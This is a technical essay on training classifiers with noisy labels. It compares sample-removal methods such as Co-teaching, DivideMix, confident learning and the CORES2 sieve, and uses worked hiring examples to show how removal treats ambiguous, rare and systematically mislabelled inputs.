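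Small-loss selection requires someone to specify the share of wrong labels, which is difficult in practice. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted, but notes that this share differs between batches and is hard to estimate. Even if exactly 20% of the labels in a large dataset are wrong, a random batch of 128 examples will often contain as few as 21 wrong labels or as many as 30. A fixed drop rate will then remove some clean labels or keep some wrong ones.

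*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates the split between clean and corrupted examples from the losses themselves. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, one for clean examples and one for corrupted ones, and calculates the probability that each example belongs to the low-loss group. Examples with a high probability keep their labels. The others lose their labels but stay in the training set as unlabeled inputs, and two networks guess labels for them. As in Co-teaching, each network uses the other's split. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix updates the split only once per epoch, so the effects of a wrong split accumulate over the whole epoch. It proposes a version that splits each batch separately.

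Confident learning, from *Confident Learning* (2019), works with predicted probabilities and sets a threshold for each class:

1. Divide the data into parts, and predict the class probabilities of each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, take all examples with that observed label and average the probabilities that the model gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
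3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the class as its likely true label. If several classes qualify, choose the one with the highest probability.
4. Flag the example as corrupted if its likely true label differs from its observed label.

*Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) explains that the original method divides the data into four parts because a model is overconfident about examples it has trained on. Each class has its own threshold because the model is generally more confident on some classes than on others. The user can drop the flagged examples or have people check them, as in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Oyen and colleagues tested CleanLab, a tool based on this procedure.

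*Confident Learning* proves that the method can find exactly the corrupted examples even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The proof assumes that the errors in the probabilities follow the same form throughout each class, that no example qualifies for two classes, and that each class's correct label is more common than any particular wrong one.

### The CORES2 sieve

CORES2 changes the loss so that the network continues to avoid fitting wrong labels later in training. It also calculates a threshold for each example from the network's predictions, so the user need not supply or estimate a noise rate.

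Write g_j(x) for the probability that the network gives to class j at input x, and π_j for the overall share of observed labels that are j. For an example with observed label y, the new loss is

−ln g_y(x) + β · Σ_j π_j · ln g_j(x).

The second term is the confidence regulariser, and β is a positive number that sets its strength. Since ln g_j becomes very negative as g_j approaches zero, the term lowers the loss when the network gives some classes a probability near zero. With two equally common classes and β = 1, the term is −0.69 for a fifty-fifty prediction and −2.31 when the network gives one class a probability of 99%. Cheng and colleagues reason that fitting wrong labels makes a network less confident, so pushing it towards confident predictions works against memorising those labels.

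The method alternates between training and removal:

1. Start with all the examples.
2. Train the network on the current examples with the regularised loss, for one or several epochs.
3. For each example in the full dataset, average the regularised loss over all K labels that the example could have had. This average is the example's threshold.
4. Keep the examples whose actual regularised loss is below their threshold, and return to step 2.

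The sieve tests the full dataset each time, so an example it removed earlier can come back. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training began with ten epochs of the plain loss. The team then raised β from 0 to 2 over thirty epochs and started removing examples at epoch 30.

The regulariser has the same value whichever label the example has. It therefore appears on both sides of the comparison in step 4 and cancels. An example stays if

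−ln g_y(x) < −(1/K) · Σ_j ln g_j(x),

which means that the probability of its observed label is above the geometric mean of all K probabilities. With two classes, the condition is g_y > √(g_y · (1 − g_y)), which is true exactly when g_y is above one half. This is the same cut-off as in the theory of early fitting. The regulariser affects what the sieve removes only through its effect on the network's predictions.

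The network's confidence matters more when there are more classes. The geometric mean of the K class probabilities is never above 1/K, so an example whose label has a probability above 1/K always stays. Cheng and colleagues use this fact to prove that the sieve never removes a clean example on which the network does better than random guessing. But examples with wrong labels can stay too. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.26, and an example with the second label stays. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.05, and only examples with the first label stay.

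The main guarantee needs the two assumptions described earlier, about certainty and about the labeller. In symbols, the second one is that T_ii(x) is above T_ij(x) for every wrong class j, where T_ij(x) is the probability that the labeller records class i as class j at input x. In addition, β must satisfy

max U_ij(x) / π_j ≤ β ≤ min (T_ii(x) − T_ij(x)) / (π_i − π_j).

U_ij(x) is the flip rate T_ij(x) if i and j are different classes. If they are the same class, it is the difference between T_jj(x) and the average of T_jj over inputs in that class. The maximum is over all inputs and all pairs of classes, and the minimum is over all inputs and all pairs where π_i is larger than π_j.

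Under these conditions, minimising the regularised loss on the observed labels is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on the clean labels. A network with unlimited capacity and enough data then assigns probability 1 to the clean label at every input. The sieve therefore keeps every clean example and removes every corrupted one.

Sometimes no β satisfies both bounds, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for inputs with extreme noise. When one of two classes is rarer, the formula allows a suitable β only if no input's flip rate into the rarer class exceeds that class's share of the observed labels. Suppose that 20% of all observed labels are positive, but the screener wrongly accepts 30% of one small group of weak applicants. The lower bound is then at least 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, while the upper bound is at most (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.67. This noise is not extreme, so the condition could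 easily fail for data like hiring decisions, where one label is much rarer than the other.

As a rough guide, Cheng and colleagues suggest raising β in proportion to the number of classes, for example 2 for ten classes and 20 for a hundred. On CIFAR-10, a β of 2 separated clean from corrupted examples well, but with a β of 0.5 or 10, many remained mixed together.

### What the sieve aims at

The guarantee only covers inputs whose clean label is certain. To find out what the network learns in general, we can average the regularised loss over the observed labels at a single input x. Label j occurs with its observed probability q_j(x), so the average is

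Σ_j [q_j(x) − β · π_j] · (−ln g_j(x)).

The term in square brackets is the weight of label j. If all the weights are positive, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to them. If a weight is negative, the network can reduce its loss by moving that class's probability towards zero. If all the weights are negative, the best confident prediction is the class whose weight is least negative, assuming the logarithms have a finite limit, as they do on a computer. In each case, the best prediction is the class with the largest weight.

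When all classes are equally common among the observed labels, β · π_j is the same for every class, so the most common observed label at x gets the largest weight. The network therefore moves toward the observed-optimal classifier, as it would in plain training.

When the classes are not equally common, the regulariser subtracts more from the common ones, which favours the rare ones. But if the clean label at x is certainly i, then q_j(x) equals T_ij(x), and the upper bound on β guarantees that label i still has the largest weight. The lower bound makes the weights of all wrong labels zero or negative, so that the best prediction is a confident one. The weights may also explain why a β of 10 worked badly on CIFAR-10. With ten equally common classes, a β of 10 subtracts 1 from every weight, so no weight can be positive. Training can then settle on any confident prediction, including a wrong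 one.

Neither β nor π_j depends on x, so the regulariser contains no information about where the labeller is biased, and removing samples adds none. At each input, a well-trained sieve keeps the most common label and removes the others, so if the most common label is wrong, it removes the correct ones. Small-loss selection has the same target, because it uses the ordinary loss and discards the labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

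Removal can still bring a network closer to its target when data are limited. It prevents the network from memorising the removed labels, and it makes the loss a more reliable guide to which classifier is better. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the second benefit with a perfect classifier, whose loss on clean data is the same for every example. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the variance of its loss is ε(1 − ε) times the squared difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. The larger the variance, the more examples it takes to recognise a good classifier.

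### Case 1

In case 1, all the applicants with a certain CV are good, and the screener rejects 30% of them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have this CV and another 400 have a weak CV, which the screener always correctly rejects. There are then 700 positive and 700 negative observed labels. The table shows the losses of a network that has learned the observed probabilities but has not memorised individual labels.

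| CV | Observed label | Applicants | Probability of observed label | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | positive | 700 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Good | negative (wrong) | 300 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Weak | negative | 400 | 1.00 | 0 |

The 300 wrong labels have the highest loss, so small-loss selection removes exactly those if the user knows that 21% of the labels are wrong. A two-cluster split should also find them, since their loss of 1.20 is well above the other two values. In confident learning, the threshold is 0.70 for both classes. The 300 wrongly rejected applicants have a 0.70 probability of being positive, so they just reach the threshold and are flagged. Real estimates would scatter around 0.70, so the method would probably miss some of them.

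CORES2 removes the same 300, because the probability of their observed label is below one half. The theorem requires β to be at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and sets no upper bound, because the two labels are equally common. As β rises from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6, the best prediction for the good CV rises from 0.70 to 0.79 to 1, but the sieve removes the same samples at all three values.

Removal is perfect here, but it doesn't change the best rule, which already accepted the good CV. Removal helps when samples are smaller. If only five applicants had this CV, there would be a 16% chance that most of their labels were negative. A network that also learned from similar CVs might still predict "positive" and remove the incorrect labels. Real CVs also differ in small details, which a large network could use to memorise the 300 errors. Their losses would then be close to zero, and a method that measured the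 losses too late would keep the errors.

Even perfect removal changes the mix of inputs. The good CV makes up 71% of the original data but 64% of what remains. Cheng and colleagues describe a correction that gives more weight to inputs that have lost more examples, but warn that errors in estimating the weights may reduce accuracy. The correction is unnecessary for a network that can fit every input separately, because such a network would learn the same rule without it.

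### Results on images

In the CORES2 paper from 2021, the advantage over earlier methods was largest when many labels were wrong and the errors depended on the input. These are the accuracies on clean test labels for CIFAR-10:

| Method | 20% of labels wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 87.16% | 75.16% | 44.64% |
| Co-teaching | 88.66% | 69.50% | 34.61% |
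| Peer loss | 89.33% | 81.09% | 73.73% |
| CORES2 | 89.50% | 82.84% | 79.66% |
| CORES2 with consistency training | 95.42% | 88.45% | 85.53% |

Peer loss, an earlier loss function that inspired the confidence regulariser, removes no examples but accounts for most of the improvement over plain training at 60% noise. Co-teaching, which removes examples, did worse than plain training at 40% and 60% noise. So the results are better evidence for the modified loss than for removal.

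The paper's separate test of each component used random noise. With 60% of labels wrong, removal with the plain loss raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.4%, and adding the regulariser raised it to 82.1%. However, another table in the paper has exactly the same figures for the regulariser, with no mention of removal, so it is unclear how much removal adds once the regulariser is in place.

Consistency training uses the images whose labels the sieve has dropped. It trains the network to make the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels wrong, this raised the accuracy of CORES2 from 37.9% to 63.1%, a bigger gain than the sieve and regulariser gave over plain training.

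CORES2 also did well on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. It reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for plain training and 69.2% for Co-teaching. Cheng and colleagues say this dataset violates their assumption about the labels because knitwear and sweaters get confused, so the method can evidently help even where its guarantee does not apply.

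More recent tests of removal give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. One set contains about 90,000 training images of tissue from bowel cancer patients, in nine classes of roughly similar size. The team added label errors that depended on the image and favoured plausible wrong classes, and they gave Co-teaching the true share of wrong labels as an input. They measured accuracy at the end of training and at the epoch that did best on held-out data with noisy labels, an epoch that a user could identify in practice.

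| Method | 20% wrong, end | 20% wrong, chosen epoch | 50% wrong, end | 50% wrong, chosen epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 86.0% | 93.4% | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Co-teaching | 90.5% | 90.3% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| DivideMix | 90.3% | 92.9% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| SCE | 87.4% | 95.1% | 56.2% | 90.4% |

SCE is a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and it doesn't remove any samples. When half the labels are wrong, the removal methods do far better at the end of training, because the other networks have memorised the errors. Stopping at the chosen epoch eliminates most of this advantage. Plain training then does better than both removal methods at 20% noise, and SCE does at least as well as they do at 50%. This fits the view that removal mainly protects against memorisation, which early stopping also does.

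With 90% of labels wrong, no method had an accuracy above 21% at the end of training. This is unsurprising, since with nine classes the correct label stops being the most common one when about 89% of labels are wrong, even if the errors are spread evenly.

Removal did worse when some classes were rare. On a set of skin images with 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching finished at 73.1% and DivideMix at 66.7%, compared with 80.0% for plain training. Ma and colleagues found that Co-teaching discarded all the clean examples of two rare classes early in training and never identified those classes correctly afterwards. The network had seen too few examples to learn these classes, so their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in other classes. When half the labels were wrong, both removal methods again beat plain training, by about ten points. On the datasets with naturally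 occurring errors, SCE and another method that does not remove examples had the best average results.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, from June 2026, compares methods on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels from imperfect classifiers. Co-teaching was slightly more accurate than plain training at every noise level: 85.6% against 84.4% with 11% of labels wrong, 82.3% against 79.1% with 19% wrong, and 65.8% against 63.3% with 48% wrong. It fell far behind plain training when a similar number of errors were concentrated on a few classes. DivideMix was less accurate than plain training throughout, reaching only 69.2% at the lowest noise level. Cheng and colleagues quote 95.7% for DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise, so the training set-up in the newer benchmark may partly explain the low result.

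All of these accuracy figures are for images, and they may not carry over well to language models. Fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few passes over each example, so the losses of clean and corrupted examples have less time to separate, but the model also has less time to memorise examples.

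## What do these methods do to inputs whose true label is uncertain?

In case 2, the screener makes no mistakes, but the data look the same as in case 1. Any method that uses only the data must therefore remove the same examples, even though their labels are now all correct.

### Case 2

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with the same CV, 70 would do the job well. A network that has learned this gives the other 30 applicants' negative labels a probability of 0.3, so CORES2 drops them all. Cheng and colleagues' proof that CORES2 keeps clean examples does not cover these 30, because it assumes the network does better than random guessing on every clean example. DivideMix would replace the 30 labels with guesses of "positive".

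Co-teaching would behave correctly if the user gave it the true share of wrong labels, which is zero. But a user who estimated that share from the lowest achievable disagreement would set it to 30%.

Removal does not reduce accuracy here. A network trained on the remaining 70 labels accepts everyone with this CV and misclassifies 30 in every 100, the fewest errors any rule can make. More generally, removal keeps the most common label at each input. If there are no labelling errors, this label is Bayes-optimal, so a network flexible enough to treat each input separately still learns the Bayes-optimal classifier.

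Removing negatives raises the probability that the network gives to the positive class. If a method drops d of the 30 negatives, the share of positives among the remaining examples is 70/(100 − d). This is 0.78 after ten removals, 0.88 after twenty and 1 after thirty. The CORES2 regulariser rewards confident predictions, so it also pushes this probability up, even before the sieve removes anything.

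Log loss penalises this overconfidence heavily. A forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on these applicants, and a forecast of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. Even a forecast of 0.5, which uses no information about the CV, does better, at 0.69. The company might not notice the problem if it cleaned its test data in the same way, because it would then measure an error rate of zero instead of 30%.

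### A decision with unequal costs

Suppose that hiring someone who does badly costs the company four times as much as turning away someone who would do well. If the second mistake costs 1 unit and an applicant has probability p of doing well, accepting them costs 4(1 − p) on average and rejecting them costs p. The company should therefore accept only applicants with p above 0.8.

For the hundred applicants in case 2, accepting everyone costs 30 × 4 = 120 units and rejecting everyone costs 70. A model trained on all the labels gives a probability of 0.7, so the company correctly rejects them. A model trained after removal gives a probability near 1, so the company accepts them and loses an extra 50 units. Removing 13 of the 30 negatives changes the decision, since 70/87 is slightly above the 0.8 threshold.

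The company could try to repair the probabilities afterwards by recalibration, which means checking how often applicants with a given score succeed. This corrects the average, but if the model no longer represents a difference between applicants, recalibration can't restore it. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) illustrates this with ten equally common kinds of input. Five have true probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the other five have 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. A predictor given only the more likely label for each kind is right 75% of the time, and so is one given the exact probabilities. But the best forecast the predictor given only labels can make for the five kinds above one half is their average, 0.75. Its loss in a simulation was 0.562, compared with 0.504 for exact probabilities.

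If the first five kinds are applicants, with 100 of each, the hiring costs are as follows.

| True probability | Exact probabilities | Forecast near 1 for all | Recalibrated forecast of 0.75 for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | reject, 55 | accept, 180 | reject, 55 |
| 0.65 | reject, 65 | accept, 140 | reject, 65 |
| 0.75 | reject, 75 | accept, 100 | reject, 75 |
| 0.85 | accept, 60 | accept, 60 | reject, 85 |
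| 0.95 | accept, 20 | accept, 20 | reject, 95 |
| Total | 275 | 500 | 375 |

Recalibration recovers a little over half of the loss. It also makes the company reject the two groups that it should accept.

A real network may lose less than this. Sevetlidis trained a small network only to classify, with a narrow layer that limited how much it could represent. The loss of its later forecasts rose only about a quarter as much as it would have if the network had kept just the more likely label. Retraining the whole network to predict probabilities removed almost all of that increase. This suggests that a company should at least store the labels it drops from training, since it may need them for a later decision with different costs.

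### How often people disagree about photographs

How much this matters depends on how common ambiguous inputs are. For photographs, researchers can measure disagreement directly with CIFAR-10H, which has between 47 and 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

Sevetlidis calculated the loss of a forecaster who knows only each image's most common label and predicts the average human response for that label. The loss rose from 0.147 to 0.243. On the tenth of images with the most disagreement, it rose by 0.497, so these images account for about half of the total increase. For most photographs, reducing the labels to the majority's choice increases the loss very little.

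Sevetlidis also trained a network on the majority labels for these images, then trained only its final part to predict the full spread of human answers. Another network learned from the full spread throughout. The second network had a much lower loss (0.77 compared with 0.94) and was no less accurate (77% compared with 70%, with wide margins of error). This experiment did not test sample removal, but a network trained after perfect removal would also see only majority labels.

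Ambiguity also limits accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. With two classes, it is the smaller of p and 1 − p, averaged over inputs. For the CV in case 2, the smaller value is 30%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies how to estimate the Bayes error from repeated labels. The simplest method is to take the share of each input's labels that disagree with the majority, then average over inputs. With few labels per input, this estimate is too low. For the CV in case 2, it would be zero with one label, 21% on average with three and 25% with five. The paper proves that for telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with about 50 labels per image, the estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points too low.

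A bigger problem is that people's disagreement may not match the real uncertainty. On the animal-or-vehicle task, the Bayes error estimated from CIFAR-10H is higher than the 0.05% error rate of a good image network. The true Bayes error can't be higher than the error rate of an actual classifier, apart from chance variation in the test set. Ushio and colleagues explain that people chose the original CIFAR-10 labels with access to larger pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken versions. They use one clean label per image to adjust the human percentages, while keeping the images in the same order from least to most likely to be an animal. The adjusted estimates are far more plausible. The method provably works if that order is right, even when the percentages are very inaccurate.

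So CIFAR-10, the benchmark researchers use most often to test sample removal, contains very little ambiguity. On the animal-or-vehicle task, ambiguity accounts for at most about 5 errors in 10,000. On the full ten-class task, the simple classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on clean labels was 99.3% accurate, so the Bayes error can't be much above 0.7%. Good results on CIFAR-10 are therefore almost no evidence of how a method treats inputs like those in case 2.

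Ambiguity is harder to measure without clean labels. Ushio and colleagues also apply their method to 32,829 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, using average review scores as the uncertain labels and final decisions as the clean ones. If the committees systematically undervalued some kinds of paper, their method would still use those decisions as clean labels.

### Disagreement about values

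On some questions, people disagree even though none of them is uncertain or mistaken. Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke is acceptable, and 70 say yes. Each of them might find it a close call and say yes about 70% of the time, or 30 of them might firmly believe that jokes of this kind are wrong. Both cases produce the same 70/30 split, so a removal method that pools the labels drops the 30 "no" labels either way.

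If annotators disagree because they are unsure, the removed labels come from different people on each joke, and everyone still has some influence on the model. If they disagree because they have different values, the method removes the same people's labels on every joke of this kind, so a group that supplied 30% of the labels has no influence on how the model judges those jokes. Following the majority may be a reasonable policy, but developers should choose it openly rather than adopt it as a side effect of a loss threshold.

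Checking for this requires a record of who gave each label. If most of the removed labels came from a few people who agree with one another, those people may share a view that the others reject. They may also have misunderstood the instructions in the same way, so someone would need to ask them to find out.

### An argument for cleaning

Despite these drawbacks, discarding minority labels can produce a better classifier than keeping them, even when every label is clean. Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove this in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* for majority voting, where several people label each input independently and the model learns only from the most common answer. (This Cheng is not the lead author of CORES2.)

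One of their constructions has inputs with two features, x₁ and x₂. The better answer is "positive" whenever x₁ is above zero. The second feature only affects how certain that answer is. With one choice of constants, the true probability of a positive label is

p = ½ + x₁ · (120 · |x₂| + 1),

cut off at 0 and 1. Nearly all inputs are of two kinds, which are equally common:

- Kind A has x₁ = 1/6 and x₂ = 0, so p is 2/3.
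- Kind B has x₁ = −1/12 and x₂ = 1/120, so p is 1/3.

The few remaining inputs have values of x₁ and x₂ drawn from bell curves centred on zero.

A logistic regression fitted to the raw labels calculates a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to a score of 0.69, and a probability of 1/3 to −0.69. To get kind A right, w₁ must be 4.16. If w₂ were zero, kind B would then have a score of −0.35 and a predicted probability of 41%, which is too high. Setting w₂ to −41.6 gives both kinds the correct probability.

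But the second feature now has ten times the weight of the first, although it doesn't affect which answer is better. On the remaining inputs, where x₂ is usually much larger than 1/120, the model gives the wrong answer almost half the time. More data would not help, because these weights are the best fit to kinds A and B, which make up nearly all the data. Replacing 120 with a larger number makes the weights even more lopsided. Cheng and Duchi prove that a similar example exists for every standard convex loss function.

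Majority votes solve the problem because, with enough votes, kind A is always labeled positive and kind B always negative. The model then only has to give each input a score with the correct sign, rather than match probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If a rule does this for every input, scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The only such rule uses x₁ alone, so the fitted model approaches it.

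The guarantee has several conditions:

- The family of models must contain the Bayes-optimal classifier.
- Each input must have a single most probable label.
- The votes must be independent draws from the true class probabilities, so the voters can't share a bias.
- The number of votes per input must grow without limit.

The last condition is hard to meet. For kind A, a vote of three people is wrong 26% of the time, and a vote of eleven is still wrong 12% of the time.

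The example also shows only a limited problem. The proof needs the remaining inputs to be rare, because otherwise the model would learn the right weights from them. The model is wrong on almost half of these inputs, but they are so rare that overall accuracy hardly falls. And the problem occurs only because a logistic regression cannot represent the true probabilities. A more flexible model could learn them from raw labels and would then make the right decisions everywhere. Cheng and Duchi acknowledge that using every label seems more efficient when the model can represent all the uncertainty. They also cite Dorner and Hardt's argument that, for comparing two classifiers, collecting more noisy labels is better than cleaning them.

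With three or more classes, raw labels fail more easily. Cheng and Duchi prove that a logistic regression trained on them can learn the wrong rule even if the probabilities it assumes are wrong only on an arbitrarily small set of inputs. Majority votes again lead to the right rule as the number of votes grows. With two classes and normally distributed inputs, an earlier result shows that raw labels are enough to learn the right rule even if the assumed probabilities are wrong everywhere.

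This is a good argument for collecting several labels per input when the model is simple, but a much weaker one for removing samples, because a sieve, unlike a majority vote, depends on the predictions of the model being trained. In the example, a sieve based on the same logistic regression would remove the minority labels from kinds A and B, as a vote would. But on its first pass, it would also remove the correct labels from almost half of the remaining inputs. Later passes might restore them, but the theorem does not cover this.

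Cheng and Duchi have a related result for datasets with only one label per input. They give each input the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This vote doesn't depend on the model either, but it needs many similar inputs with the same best answer.

### Rare inputs

Some inputs have no close neighbours. Suppose an applicant for a software job has spent ten years as a ship's engineer. The screener correctly judges that they would do well, but most CVs that are even loosely similar have negative labels. A network that has mainly learned common patterns will give this positive label a low probability, so a removal method is likely to drop the example. With only one such example, the method can't distinguish an exception from an error. Co-teaching failed in a similar way in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where it removed two rare skin conditions from the training data.

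*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses how the success of noise-handling methods depends on how often an input appears in the training data. If an input's correct label is certain and labellers get it wrong 30% of the time, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is 30% if it appears once, 16% if it appears five times and about 2% if it appears 25 times. Liu proves that peer loss, and a method that corrects the loss using known flip rates, usually help on frequent inputs but have a substantial chance of making things worse on rare ones. Liu conjectures, but does not prove, that the same is true of sample removal.

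Rare inputs also complicate the view that memorisation should be prevented. Liu builds on a model by Feldman in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a network can learn a rare input's label only by memorising it. In a dataset of n examples, misclassifying an input that appears once adds roughly 1/n to the error. This is tiny, but many datasets contain many rare inputs, and the errors add up. Real inputs are not completely unrelated, so a network can often learn something about a rare input from others. But what it learns from the other CVs would mislead it about the ship's engineer.

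Liu warns that the rare examples may come from historically disadvantaged groups, who then bear more of the errors. Liu advises against dropping rare examples and suggests collecting several labels for each instead. This would cost less than relabelling the whole dataset and would also help with ambiguous examples. If ten independent screeners all approve of the engineer, the original label was probably right. If they split seven to three, the CV is probably ambiguous, and a model that needs accurate probabilities should learn from all ten labels.

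## What happens to sample removal when errors are concentrated on one kind of input?

In cases 3 and 4, the screener wrongly rejects so many CVs of one kind that rejections outnumber acceptances for that kind, even though most of those applicants are good. Methods that treat the most common label as correct then remove the correct acceptances.

### Cases 3 and 4

Take a hundred applicants from each case, and a network that has learned the observed probabilities but has not memorised individual applicants.

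| Case | Observed label | Applicants | Clean or corrupted | Loss | CORES2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | positive | 40 | all clean | 0.92 | drops |
| 3 | negative | 60 | all corrupted | 0.51 | keeps |
| 4 | positive | 49 | all clean | 0.71 | drops |
| 4 | negative | 51 | 30 clean, 21 corrupted | 0.67 | keeps |

In case 3, the method keeps the 60 wrong labels and drops the 40 correct ones. In case 4, it keeps all 21 corrupted labels and drops 49 clean ones. Small-loss selection ranks the labels in the same order. The second network in Co-teaching doesn't help, because both networks learn the same mistake from the same labels.

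In Case 4, the expected shares of positive and negative labels are so close that chance can affect which ones the method removes. With 100 applicants, there is about a 38% chance that positive labels outnumber negative ones, and the method would then keep the positives. With 10,000 applicants, that chance falls to about 2%, so more data makes the wrong removal more likely.

Confident learning can behave differently, because its thresholds depend on the other examples in each class. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 applicants with the CV from case 3, plus 400 weak applicants whom the screener always rejects. The positive threshold is 0.40, the average probability among the observed positives, and the negative threshold is 0.76. The case 3 applicants reach the positive threshold but not the negative one, so the method correctly flags the 600 wrong rejections. If the dataset also includes 1,000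 strong applicants from group A, whom the screener always accepts, the positive threshold rises to 0.83. The case 3 applicants then reach neither threshold, and the method flags nobody. The screener's errors are the same in both datasets, so the method caught them in the first only because of which other applicants it contained.

### How repeated rounds entrench the error

Most removal methods alternate between training and removal, and each round makes the next more one-sided. Suppose a method gradually drops the 49 positive labels in case 4. The share of positives among the remaining labels falls to 43% (39/90) after 10 removals, 36% after 20, and zero after all 49. The loss on a positive label starts at 0.71, barely above the 0.67 for a negative one, but reaches 1.01 after 20 removals and keeps rising.

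CORES2 can restore a dropped label only if the network later gives that label a probability above one half. A network retrained on 51 negatives and no positives will give the positive label a probability near zero, unless similar CVs with positive labels raise it.

For a network that can treat each CV separately, removal does not change the decision, since plain training would reject these applicants too. But removal does discard evidence. In the full data for case 3, the screener accepted 40% of the applicants. If the company later learned that the screener rejects 60% of good candidates, it could work out that all of these applicants were good. It could not do so from the cleaned data, where the screener appears to have rejected every applicant.

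### Why no β works in case 3

The CORES2 guarantee requires the correct label to be more common than any wrong one at every input. In case 3, the screener records a good applicant as positive 40% of the time and as negative 60% of the time, so T_ii − T_ij is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The upper bound on β is this difference divided by the difference between the overall shares of the two labels. In the larger dataset above, 58% of the 2,400 observed labels are positive and 42% are negative, so the upper bound is −0.2/0.167 = −1.2. The lower bound is at least 0.6/0.417 = 1.44, so no β satisfies both. For such inputs, Cheng and colleagues suggest other techniques, such as pruning them from the data, but the company would first have to know which CVs those are.

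There is an odd exception when the wrong label is also the more common one overall. The proof requires that

β · (π_i − π_j) ≤ T_ii(x) − T_ij(x)

for every pair of classes. If the dataset had 2,000 weak applicants instead of 400, 35% of its labels would be positive and 65% negative. For the CV in case 3, the inequality becomes −0.3β ≤ −0.2, which holds for any β above 0.67. With β at 2, the regularised loss would favour the correct answer for all three kinds of applicant, and the sieve would drop the 600 wrong rejections. This works because the regulariser favours rare labels, and the correct label happens to be the rare one. It would also make the network accept applicants with a CV that truly leads to success only 40% of the time, which is a mistake.

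### Landed aircraft

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, tested this kind of error on images. They call noise subclass-dominant when the most common observed label in some subclass is wrong. Their example is the Sphynx, a cat without whiskers. If annotators rely on whiskers to tell cats from dogs, they may label most Sphynxes as dogs while labelling other cats correctly. When each image has only one possible true label, such a subclass is a disagreement region.

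In their first experiment, they divided the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 into flying and landed ones and relabelled every landed one as a car, which made only 2.7% of all labels wrong. They then trained a standard image network for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they counted the corrupted examples the network already fitted, meaning that its prediction matched the wrong label.

When the errors were random, the network fitted few of the wrong labels early in training, so early stopping could separate them from the clean ones. When landed aircraft were labelled as cars, it fitted the wrong labels from the start. Bai and colleagues explain that networks first learn whatever many similar examples share. Landed aircraft look alike and all have the same wrong label, so the network learns to classify them as cars just as it learns other common patterns.

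This test is harder than case 3 because no landed aircraft has a correct label. The only possible sign that the labels are wrong is that landed aircraft resemble flying ones.

The usual order of learning can fail for other reasons too. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks learning modular arithmetic, and a small network trained on MNIST, at first fitted wrong labels slightly faster than clean ones. These networks processed the whole dataset before each update, whereas most training uses small batches.

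### Whales labeled as fish

For a larger test, Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 kinds of object into 20 classes of five subclasses each. They trained networks to predict the 20 classes. In each class, they relabelled some images from one subclass as the next class on the list. For example, "aquatic mammals" contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, and they relabelled some whales as "fish".

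Since each subclass is a fifth of its class, an overall error rate of 12% means 60% of the labels in the chosen subclasses are wrong, the same rate as in case 3. An overall rate of 20% means all of them are wrong. The dataset is called CIFAR20-SDN. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels for plain training and some of the methods compared.

| Method | 12% of labels wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
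| Plain training (cross-entropy) | 70.42% | 65.23% |
| TopoFilter | 69.04% | 62.97% |
| BLTM | 70.46% | 63.96% |
| VolMinNet | 72.45% | 65.20% |
| CDR | 72.61% | 67.00% |
| NoiseCluster | 80.20% | 72.67% |

At 20% noise, five of the seven earlier methods did worse than plain training, though VolMinNet was only 0.03 points behind. TopoFilter, a removal method that keeps the largest connected group of similar images in each class, came last. BLTM, by Yang and colleagues, is designed to estimate the Bayes-optimal label. VolMinNet estimates a table of flip rates between classes, which cannot represent errors that affect whales but not seals. Its estimate spread the errors over all the classes, although whales were only ever mislabeled as fish. CDR, the best of the earlier methods, requires the true error rate as an input. NoiseCluster is the team's own method.

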